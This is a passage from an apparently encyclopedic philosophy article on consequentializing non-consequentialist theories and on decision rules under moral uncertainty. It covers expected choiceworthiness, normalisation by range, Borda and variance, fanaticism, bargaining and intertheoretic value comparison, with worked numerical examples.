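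Theories that leave people free to favour themselves face the same problem. In the encyclopedia's example, someone has two painkillers. She needs both to relieve her own pain, but one each would relieve the equal pain of two strangers. Helping the strangers would be better overall, yet she seems free to do either. What Portmore calls Schefflerian utilitarianism allows this by using two rankings, one by other people's welfare and one by everyone's welfare with the agent's own multiplied by ten. An act is right unless some alternative ranks higher on both. If each person's relief is worth 1, keeping the pills scores 0 on others' welfare and 10 on the weighted total, while giving them away scores 2 on both. Neither act ranks higher on both, so both are right.

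A single function could match this only by giving the two acts equal scores. Suppose a clinic could use the same pills to relieve three strangers. Keeping the pills is still right, because it leads by 10 to 3 on the weighted total, so helping three would also need the same score as keeping them. Helping two and helping three would then have equal scores, but helping three must score higher because it ranks above helping two on both rankings. Brown notes that Portmore's theory violates dominance. In this example, when all three acts are available, helping two is wrong and keeping the pills is right.

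Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, because a view that fitted every possible theory would have no content.

### A ranking for each person

Several philosophers reply that Brown's model leaves out agent-relative rankings like Abe's. Two runners in a race both aim to win, although winning means something different for each. In the same way, everyone might share the single aim of bringing about what is best relative to themselves. The ranking would order pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone. A world in which only Abe breaks a promise would rank low when paired with Abe and high when paired with Bert.

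Brown answers that if one such ranking fits a theory, many do. Abe chooses only among pairs that contain Abe, and Bert only among pairs that contain Bert, so moving all of Bert's pairs above or below Abe's changes no verdict. Brown concludes that on an agent-relative theory there are many things to maximise, one for each person.

A consequentializer could accept this and stop requiring a single ranking for everyone, since Abe's verdicts may still determine one ranking of worlds for Abe. Whether to call the result consequentialism is partly a matter of definition. But this approach gives each person a separate function, and the verdicts do not determine how a score on Abe's function compares with a score on Bert's.

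Brown also concedes that his model makes agent neutrality easier to violate, because it allows any agent to face any set of worlds, even worlds in which she never existed. If agents could face only worlds they could bring about, perhaps no two agents would ever face the same set. Agent neutrality would then rule nothing out, but no verdict would compare Abe's worlds with Bert's.

Mark Schroeder's objection is different. He argues that "better relative to Abe" is a technical notion with no clear connection to "better", so people who are attracted to the idea of bringing about the best outcome have no reason to be attracted to the relative version. Portmore replies that the best outcome relative to Abe is the one Abe has most reason to prefer. Dreier adds that it is fitting for each parent to prefer the safety of their own children. Both replies make the ranking intelligible, but as a ranking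 of what each person should prefer, which can differ from what is better.

### Gaps in the ranking

Brown also considers incomplete rankings, where it matters whether the right options are the greatest ones (those at least as good as every alternative) or the undominated ones (those to which no alternative is better). If two worlds are unranked against each other, neither is at least as good as the other, so neither is greatest. If only the greatest options were right, both would be wrong, and a consequentialist could allow for moral dilemmas after all.

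Brown thinks the right options should be the undominated ones, those with no better alternative. Suppose he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If no sight is more impressive, he has kept his promise, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge are unranked against each other. An undominated option is therefore one of the best, and a consequentialist cannot say that one of the best options is wrong. Every finite set of worlds has an undominated member, so dilemmas are again impossible.

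However, dominance is no longer guaranteed, and an incomplete ranking can fit the satisficing theory. This ranking puts one world below another if its total well-being is less than 0.8 times the other's, and otherwise leaves different worlds unranked. The world with a total of 80 then ranks below the world with 120 but is unranked against the world with 100. As long as totals are positive, total well-being is a Richter-Peleg function for this ranking, though it also puts 100 above 80, which the ranking does not.

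Brown objects that this ranking isn't the only one that fits. Two different worlds with the same total could be equally good or unranked without changing any verdict. If he still required exactly one ranking, only theories on which no two different worlds are ever equally good could pass, a result he finds unattractive. This matters less to someone who only wants to represent the verdicts, since any of the rankings will do. But we may not be able to tell from judgements of right and wrong whether two outcomes are equally good or incomparable.

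### Which properties matter, and how

Some theories do not fit even an incomplete ranking. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss an example from Amartya Sen about a guest who is too polite to take the largest piece of cake. She may take either the medium or the small piece when there is also a large one, but she must take the small piece when only those two are offered. To fit the second case, a ranking must put small above medium, but then taking the medium piece would be wrong in the first case too.

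One response is to treat "medium when there is a larger piece" and "medium when there is not" as different outcomes. But if every description includes the whole choice situation, consequentializing becomes trivial, because no outcome ever appears in two situations. A function that gives 1 to each right option and 0 to each wrong one will then match any set of verdicts, as long as every situation has at least one right option. Dietrich and List object that such a ranking is uninformative, because it only lists the verdicts in another format.

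They instead represent a theory by which properties matter in each situation and how they matter. A weighing relation compares sets of properties, and an option is right if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every available alternative. Some properties, such as a total well-being of 80, belong to an option wherever it appears. Others, such as being the largest piece on offer, depend on the situation. For the satisficing theory, the only relevant property is having at least 0.8 times the well-being of every alternative, and having this property outweighs lacking it.

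They apply the method to a case from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but offers to spare nine if a passer-by, Jim, kills one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should accept. On a theory that prohibits killing, it also matters whether an option involves killing by the person choosing, and any option with that property ranks below any option without it, so Jim must refuse. The captain's killing of the ten has that property only when the captain is the one choosing.

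Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if all the relevant properties belong to options in themselves. By this standard, utilitarianism is consequentialist, while the satisficing theory and the prohibition on killing are not.

Dietrich and List's method can also turn what looks like a cycle into a ranking. Suppose we could cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight one. Dietrich and List stipulate that these options have total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Someone influenced by Larry Temkin might prefer the second option to the first and the third to the second, but still prefer the first to the third.

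To explain this, Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful. Curing the slight impairments is disrespectful only when saving the life is an alternative. The theory ranks any respectful option above any disrespectful one, and ranks options that are alike in this respect by welfare. We could score the six combinations of welfare and respectfulness from 6 (best) to 1. Curing the slight impairments then scores 6 when the alternative is curing the considerable impairments, which scores 5, but only 3 when the alternative is curing the terminal illness, which scores 4. A function can therefore represent how the theory weighs these properties, although no function of the three options alone could match its verdicts.

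### The same verdicts for different reasons

Different accounts of what matters can produce the same verdicts. Dietrich and List use egoism as an example. On one version, Abe's welfare matters when Abe chooses, and Bert's welfare matters when Bert chooses. On the other, the same property, the chooser's own welfare, matters in every case. The two versions agree about every act. Dietrich and List compare this to W. V. Quine's point that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations, and they conclude that verdicts underdetermine moral theories.

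Dreier regards a moral theory and the consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as two notations for one view, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two notations for temperature. His reason, which he takes from Foot, is that we have no concept of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose.

Schroeder replies that many critics of consequentialism do have such an idea. He cites a theory Robert Nozick considers, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, while an act either violates the constraint or doesn't. It is natural to call the first consideration goodness and to say that both contribute to choiceworthiness.

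The distinction affects what a single ranking can record. Schroeder describes acts that are "better but wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes. If the benefit falls just short of what would justify the vaccination, a consequentialized ranking places it at best just below the least good permissible act, next to acts such as giving slightly too little to charity. Unlike a single number, two separate rankings would show that the vaccination does well on goodness and badly on the constraint.

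Many critics of consequentializing also argue that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that broken promises are bad, if at all, only because breaking a promise is wrong. Portmore's *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* answers that a consequentialist can explain the ranking itself in Kantian terms. On the view he calls "Kantsequentialism", an act is right because no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, but outcomes in which the agent uses someone merely as a means rank low because people are owed respect. A commenter on his post objected that a person's reason for keeping a promise is that she made it, which is a fixed feature of her situation, not something she brings about by keeping it.

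Paul Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, argues that even the verdicts fail to match for Kantian and Aristotelian theories. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. The gangster and a virtuous customer who also pays both perform the right act, but only she acts rightly, because only she pays for the right reasons. Hurley compares this to the difference between a true belief and knowledge. If the ranking leaves out people's reasons, it doesn't capture the verdict that the gangster does not act rightly. If it includes them, the best outcome is that the agent does the right thing for the right reasons, and the ranking repeats the original theory.

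A consequentializer could say that judgements about reasons evaluate the person instead of the act. Hurley replies that for Aristotle and Kant they are fundamental judgements about acts. If he is right, including reasons in outcomes defeats the claim that Kantians are really consequentialists. Including them is less of a problem for someone who only wants a ranking to work with, because a ranking that repeats the theory still represents it. Hurley says he does not object to people who consequentialize only for practical purposes.

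Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, points out that anyone who accepts a list of commandments can adopt the ranking of outcomes that matches it, without accepting that the ranking is what makes acts right. Consequentialists and their opponents could then use the same function and disagree about why it is correct.

Schroeder doubts that a format is neutral just because different moral theories can share it, since a format makes some questions easier to ask than others. His example is cost-effectiveness analysis in health, which in its simplest form adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Economists know how to include a concern for distribution, but they rarely do, even though many of them think distribution matters.

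### From verdicts to numbers

Brown's test concerns choices between outcomes that are certain, so a theory that passes it yields only an ordering. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids breaking promises and otherwise favours welfare, which runs from 0 to 100. Welfare divided by 101, minus the number of broken promises, represents the theory's ranking of outcomes. So does a function that subtracts 10 for each broken promise instead of 1. On either function, no gain in welfare makes up for an additional broken promise.

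The functions rank options differently only when there is risk, so we cannot choose between them using verdicts about outcomes that are sure to happen. If we rank gambles by their average score, a one per cent chance of breaking a promise cancels out about one point of welfare on the first function and about ten points on the second. An absolutist might reject both functions, because she thinks even a tiny chance of breaking a promise outweighs any gain in welfare.

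Seth Lazar rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to extend it to choices under uncertainty. Schroeder thinks the method is more promising for this limited purpose than for all purposes, but it may not work for some theories. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele ask how someone who believes in duties would rank an act with an even chance of fulfilling an obligation or being morally neutral. A Kantian may reject the question, because if the rightness of an act depends on the principle the agent acts on and not on what happens, chance does not affect whether the act is right.

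Even when two theories each yield a function, the functions may not share a unit, so adding their scores would require a separate rule for putting them on a common scale.

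## Putting moral theories on a common scale by statistical rules

A common scale matters most to someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20, which would pay for either a meal out or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She faces what philosophers call moral uncertainty. She knows all the relevant facts but doesn't know whether she has to give the money away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

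The most widely discussed rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each theory, Alice multiplies the choiceworthiness of an option by her credence in the theory, which is her degree of confidence in it from 0 to 1. She adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If she has credence *p*ᵢ in theory *i*, and *C*ᵢ is that theory's choiceworthiness function, the total for option *x* is

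Σ *p*ᵢ*k*ᵢ*C*ᵢ(*x*),

where *k*ᵢ is a positive scaling factor that converts the theory's units into common ones. Philosophers often leave the factors out by assuming that the functions share a unit already.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) describes someone who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. She has a credence of one third in Kantian ethics, on which she should tell the truth, and two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which she should lie. The first three columns of the table give Baker's illustrative scores and the total when both factors are 1. The last column shows the result when the Kantian factor is 0.01 instead.

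| Option | Kantian score | Utilitarian score | Total, both factors 1 | Total, Kantian factor 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 | 1 |

With both factors at 1, she should tell the truth even though she is twice as confident in utilitarianism, because the options differ by 110 points on the Kantian theory and by only one on the utilitarian theory. With the smaller factor she should lie, as she should whenever the Kantian factor is below 1/55. Each theory is compatible with all of these factors, since rescaling a theory's scores does not change how it ranks the options.

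Choosing the factors means making an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how a difference in value on one theory compares with a difference on another. Some philosophers look for grounds for such claims in the theories' moral content. Statistical rules instead calculate each factor from the spread of that theory's scores.

### Equal ranges and rankings

In 2000 Ted Lockhart proposed that the best available option should get the same top score on every theory, and the worst the same bottom score. If these scores are 1 and 0, lying in Baker's case gets 0 on the Kantian theory and 1 on the utilitarian theory, and truth-telling gets the reverse. Lying then has an expected score of two thirds, and truth-telling one third. When there are two options and two theories disagree about which is better, this rule picks the one favored by the more credible theory, however much seems to be at stake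 on the other theory.

Economists had already considered the same rule for comparing people's utilities, and Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical. Andrew Sepielli later asked why Lockhart had fixed the gap between the best and worst options rather than the gap between the best option and the average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, answer that some rules treat mirror-image theories differently. Suppose that on one theory a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good, while on its mirror image a few are wonderful and the rest are about equally bad. On the first theory, the average is close to the best, so Sepielli's alternative magnifies that theory's scores and gives it more influence than its mirror image, whereas Lockhart's rule treats the two alike.

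They reject Lockhart's rule for a different reason. In their example, Sophie has a credence of 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has a credence of 1 per cent in an absolutist theory on which lying is wrong and nearly all other acts are equally acceptable. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If the range over all possible options is the same on both theories, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the fall from the best possible outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian theory. So she should not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at one end of its range or the other.

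Some theories only rank options, so they have no gaps to rescale. For these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a voting method named after Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of available options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The best option has the highest total score across theories, with each score weighted by the credence in that theory. In this example, based on one of theirs, three theories rank options X, Y and Z.

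| Credence | Ranking | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | X, Y, Z | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.34 | Y, Z, X | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.31 | Z, Y, X | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | −0.60 | 0.68 | −0.08 |

Someone who followed her favourite theory would choose X, even though she has a combined credence of 0.65 in theories that rank it last. The Borda rule selects Y, which none of the theories ranks last.

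The rule does not always favour a compromise. If she has equal credence in the ranking X, Y, Z and in its reverse, all three options tie at zero. Someone might prefer Y because it avoids the risk of choosing the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this preference would be risk-averse, and that expected choiceworthiness is neutral about risk by default. They don't use the Borda rule for theories with interval scales, because it counts every step in a ranking as equal even when one gap is far larger than another.

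### Equal variance

For theories with interval scales, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour equalising the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They do this by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which only keeping promises matters, and 0.6 in a theory on which only welfare matters. The table names her four options by whether she keeps her promise and how much welfare results. Each pair of scores lists the promise theory's score first.

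| Option | Original scores | Equal range | Total | Equal variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, 50 | 1, 50 | 1, 0.5 | 0.70 | 2, 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Break, 100 | 0, 100 | 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0, 2.83 | 1.70 |
| Keep, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.40 | 2, 0 | 0.80 |
| Break, 50 | 0, 50 | 0, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0, 1.41 | 0.85 |

If the theories are scaled to have equal ranges, she should keep her promise and produce 50 units of welfare, but if they are scaled to have equal variances, she should break it and produce 100. All the promise scores lie at an end of the scale, while half of the welfare scores are in the middle. The promise theory therefore has the larger standard deviation relative to its range, so dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation reduces its influence.

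The main argument for equal variance is that theories with equal credence should equally influence what a person does. Average utilitarians rank outcomes by average wellbeing and total utilitarians by the sum. If we assume that the two theories have equal stakes in worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice, because real populations contain billions of people. Average utilitarianism does so if we instead assume equal stakes in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues regard both assumptions as partisan.

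They make "equal say" precise in two ways. The first is geometric and, with two options, plots each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. A theory that gives both options the same score lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the diagonal can measure its influence. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is five times as far from the diagonal as one with scores of 3 and 4. For any finite number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

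The result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the changes needed to make a theory's scores equal, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median score, and if it is the largest of those changes, the argument supports Lockhart's equal ranges. Straight-line distance has the mathematical advantage of treating all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that it is not obviously the right measure.

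Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. They assume complete uncertainty about how a person's credence is divided among theories, and ask how a tiny increase in her credence in one theory would affect her decisions. If power is measured only by how often the increase changes her decision, theories have equal power when the average difference between pairs of options is the same for each. If the measure also includes how much better the new decision is according to the theory that gained credence, theories have equal power only when their variances are equal. They prefer the second measure because, on a utilitarian theory, changing a decision about a pinprick matters much less than changing one about a million deaths.

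A critic can reject the aim of giving theories equal say, since theories can't be treated unfairly the way people can. And if little is at stake on a theory, its scores should presumably reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They also suggest more modest uses for the rule, such as limiting the influence of extreme theories or reaching a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare.

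### Which options count

In the promise example, nobody would choose "Keep, 0" or "Break, 50", because each has an alternative that is equally good on one theory and better on the other. Removing both changes the range rule's verdict from keeping the promise to breaking it, because only two options remain and she has more credence in the welfare theory.

The variance rule has a similar problem. Adding a second copy of "Keep, 0" lowers the standard deviation of the promise scores from 0.5 to 0.49 and raises that of the welfare scores from 35.4 to 37.4. The promise theory gains influence, so "Keep, 50" overtakes "Break, 100". Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that duplicate options should not affect what a conscientious person does. Weighting options by probability partly solves the problem, because splitting an option in two then leaves the variance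 unchanged. But Gustafsson points out that adding a duplicate can still change the variance if only the available options count.

Rules based only on the available options can also lead to cycles. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories. From best to worst, the first ranks the options X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. When only two options are available, the range and variance rules both select the one that two of the three theories rank higher, so she should choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

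Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate the variance across every decision a person might face. Each theory then has one scaling factor for all decisions, so a decision about lying can have high stakes on a Kantian theory and low stakes on a utilitarian one. This rule is very hard to apply because it requires knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. They reply that they are describing which choice is correct, and that people may need a simpler procedure for finding it. Baker says that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book, published the same year, tentatively counts only the options available in the decision at hand instead.

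Counting all possible options also requires deciding how much weight each one has. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a person's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would assign before any evidence. If they used her current probabilities instead, the scaling factors would change as she learned more. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what she should do now depends on probabilities she started with. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies this choice of weights.

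### Three views of the far future

Different rules can give opposite answers even when the theories are closely related. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, August 2025) considers someone who gives one-third credence to each of three utilitarian views. The views differ in whether value has an upper limit, a lower limit, or neither.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
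|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best feasible future is one in which things go exceptionally well. In a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, on Earth or beyond. If value has no limits, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with filling the reachable universe with flourishing lives. On the other two views, its value is most of the way to the upper limit.

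She has to choose between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. To simplify, we can score a near-best future as the best feasible one and dystopia as the worst.

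The scores in the table fix extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view. Common-sense utopia averages about 0.533, so the safe option scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.533, or about 0.53. The worst future averages −3,334, so the ambitious option scores 0.7 − 333.4, or about −333. This low score comes from the view with only an upper limit, since the ambitious option scores 0.6 on each of the other two views.

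We can multiply each view's scores by a different factor, keep extinction at 0 and average again. The table below lists the factors in the same order as the views above.

| What is equal across views | Factors | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between extinction and the best future | 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Gap between the worst and best futures | 1/2, 1/2, 1/10,001 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
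| Gaps matched by comparing pairs of views | 10,000, 1, 1 | 167 | 1,667 |

The pairwise method uses the content of the views instead of statistics. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about the value of bad outcomes, so the worst future should have the same score on both. The two views with an upper limit seem to agree about the value of good outcomes, so the best future should have the same score on both. Applying these two judgements multiplies the unlimited view's scores by 10,000, and the ambitious option wins easily.

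Equalising the variance requires a probability distribution over all possible futures, and four scores are not enough to determine one. Using their own assumptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that the safe option is slightly better than the other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject any rule that fixes the scale by two outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. If value has no limits, the best feasible future turned out to be enormously better than it had seemed. Someone who kept that future's score at 1 would have had to shrink every other score on the unlimited view. They would then have given that view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in choices whose effects had not changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it absurd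 that learning the universe is bigger should make this view irrelevant.

The variance rule avoids this result only if its probabilities stay fixed when she gets the news. If she updated them, value would vary far more on the unlimited view, and dividing by the larger standard deviation would again reduce that view's weight. Avoiding the result therefore depends on the fundamental prior that Gustafsson finds implausible.

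MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that the gap between extinction and the best future should count for more on the unlimited view than on the others, because both the variance rule and pairwise comparison support this. According to a footnote to Forethought's essay, however, a supporter of the unlimited view who didn't yet know what the universe was like would want the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in ours. If the theories get equal say across all those possible worlds, the unlimited view might have very little influence in this one.

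### Choices made in sequence

In a paper with Olle Torpman, Gustafsson defended My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory is most credible. He now rejects it because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than an available alternative. His argument also applies to the Borda, range and variance rules when they count only the available options.

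Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, T1 and T2. A new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between two options, Up and Down, whose values depend on which theory the argument supports.

| Theory the argument supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
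| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Up is better on whichever theory the argument supports. With two options, all of these rules choose the option that is better on the more credible theory, so she chooses Up in either case. If T1 is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of supporting it, so the expected value of this plan on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 on T2. Always choosing Down would be worth 4 on both, so she can see before the argument appears that it is the better plan on each theory, without comparing the units of T1 and T2.

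Because it may seem strange for the stakes to depend on which theory gains support, Gustafsson gives a longer example in which a separate random event determines them. With the same change in credence, the plan these rules recommend has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always choosing Down.

A defender of the rules could tell her to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new moral argument, and that nothing makes the starting time special. Another reply is to count every option in the whole sequence of decisions. This avoids the bad plan, but it makes her choice depend on options she can no longer reach. Counting all possible options instead does not work for the range rule, because a theory like total utilitarianism has no best or worst possible option.

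A fixed exchange rate between T1 and T2 also avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. If one unit on T1 always equals one unit on T2, she chooses Down in both cases. If a unit on T2 is always worth a tenth of a unit on T1, she chooses Up when the argument supports T1 and Down when it supports T2. That plan is worth 4.6 on T1 and 2.8 on T2, so it is better than always choosing Down according to T1 but worse according to T2. Gustafsson therefore suggests that maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, though he leaves open whether rational people must be certain of one theory.

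The variance rule sets a fixed exchange rate between moral theories if it covers all decisions and its probabilities don't change. The argument about sequences then doesn't apply to it, and Gustafsson's remaining objection is to where the probabilities come from.

### High stakes at low credence

A fixed exchange rate can let a very unlikely theory control a decision, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining credence is in a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, a lie is in expectation as bad as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so she should not lie even to save billions of people.

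The problem is worse when the stakes are infinite. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that does slight harm. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units. He has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which, if we represent it with numbers, lying is infinitely bad. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

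MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises when people are uncertain about facts. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the reward is large enough. MacAskill and colleagues expect the best solution to that problem to work for moral uncertainty too.

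Baker doubts that solutions to Pascal's mugging also work for uncertainty about moral theories. One solution is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. A person may be able to limit her own utility function, but she can't limit every moral theory she takes seriously. Total utilitarianism, for example, holds that each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, without limit. Another solution is to ignore possibilities that we know to be false, such as the mugger having the powers he claims. Baker argues that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false, and that it would be overconfident to dismiss absolutism when philosophers such as Kant seem to have accepted it.

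MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings without meaningful gaps and applying the Borda rule to them, which avoids infinite scores. This doesn't help with theories that have an interval scale and enormous finite stakes.

Equalising the variance prevents any theory from having enormous stakes in general, but Baker thinks the drawback outweighs this benefit. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems that she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling, because far more is at stake if Singer is right. But if the theories' variances are equalised, Dudeism has as much influence as Singer's view. Calculating variance across all decisions would let her treat some decisions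 as more important than others on each theory, but not treat Singer's view as having higher stakes overall.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, avoid a common scale by replacing expected choiceworthiness with bargaining. They divide a person's resources among imaginary representatives, one for each moral theory, in proportion to her credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares separately or make a deal. Jane, for example, has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Acting separately, one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both would prefer a deal to spend all the money on malaria nets.

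Kaczmarek and colleagues find the deal using a solution from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, they calculate how much each theory gains compared with separate spending, then choose the option with the highest product of gains. In their model, separate spending scores 0 on both theories and funding only malaria nets scores 3 on both, so the product is 9, the highest available. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the best option stays the same and no theory can gain influence through larger numbers alone. But this also means that if someone has equal credence in Singer's view and Dudeism, the two views' representatives start with equal shares of her resources, however much more is at stake on Singer's view.

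## Whether rival moral theories share a unit of value

Statistical rules and bargaining would be unnecessary if moral theories already shared a unit of value. Edward Gracely denied in 1996 that they do. He compared total utilitarianism with a person-affecting version that ignores the happiness of people who never come to exist, and asked whether a small loss on the second theory matters more or less than a large loss on the first. His answer, quoted in Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), was that there is "no abstract scale" of wrongness outside "the rank provided within a theory".

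Broome has similar doubts about comparing total and average utilitarianism. The first measures value in wellbeing and the second in wellbeing per person, and he thinks averaging them would be like averaging a distance and a speed. James Hudson imagines someone who thinks either pleasure or self-realisation is the only good, but doesn't know which. She is certain one of them is worthless, so Hudson concludes that she cannot have a common measure for both.

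Suppose someone claims that breaking a promise is as bad on a Kantian theory as 30 headaches are on a hedonistic one. A sceptic might doubt that the claim means anything, since neither theory ranks the two together. Another might understand it but doubt that anything could make it true. A third might accept that it is true or false but doubt that anyone could find out which. Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, raises the third doubt about someone torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. If she ought to kill one person only when doing so saves at least seven, how could anyone establish that the threshold is seven and not six or twelve? A definition might remove the first doubt but leave the other two.

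Some sceptics argue from examples. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Suppose a unit of total wellbeing has the same value on total utilitarianism as a unit of average wellbeing has on average utilitarianism. A person who maximises expected value should then support the policy unless her credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden finds this conclusion crazy. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such cases show, at most, that some theories are not comparable.

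In other cases the comparison seems obvious. If two utilitarians disagree only about whether animals count, saving a human life seems worth the same on both views. People also compare moral outlooks when they say, for example, that Laura used to see stealing from large companies as a minor wrong and now considers it outrageous. A sceptic could say that Laura has only moved stealing down her ranking of acts. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rankings alone would not explain why someone who thinks eating chicken is probably fine should still avoid it in case it is gravely wrong. That answer is not decisive, because a sceptic could work from rankings alone by converting each act's position among all possible acts into a percentile and averaging the percentiles across theories.

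Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives a more general argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each theory a value function whose unit is arbitrary. If value on a theory consists only in how the theory ranks gambles, no fact could make one theory's unit larger than another's. Comparing value across theories therefore requires something beyond their separate rankings.

### Theories with common content

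Tarsney looks for it in what theories have in common. In his main example, Clara is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure is good in itself, but she doesn't know whether beauty is too. Nothing in her uncertainty concerns the value of pleasure, so pleasure can supply the unit. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence that only pleasure matters is *p*, the expected value of an option is

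hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons.

Suppose *p* is 0.6. An option with 10 hedons and no beauty scores 10, and one with 4 hedons and 12 aesthetons scores 8.8. If *p* falls to 0.4, the second option's score rises to 11.2 and Clara should choose it.

A third theory can make it possible to compare two that have nothing in common. Someone might divide her credence among the view that only pleasure matters, the view that only knowledge matters, and a view on which both do. The last view has an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge, which she can use to compare the other two. Hudson's argument therefore works only for someone who is certain that pleasure and self-realisation are not both good.

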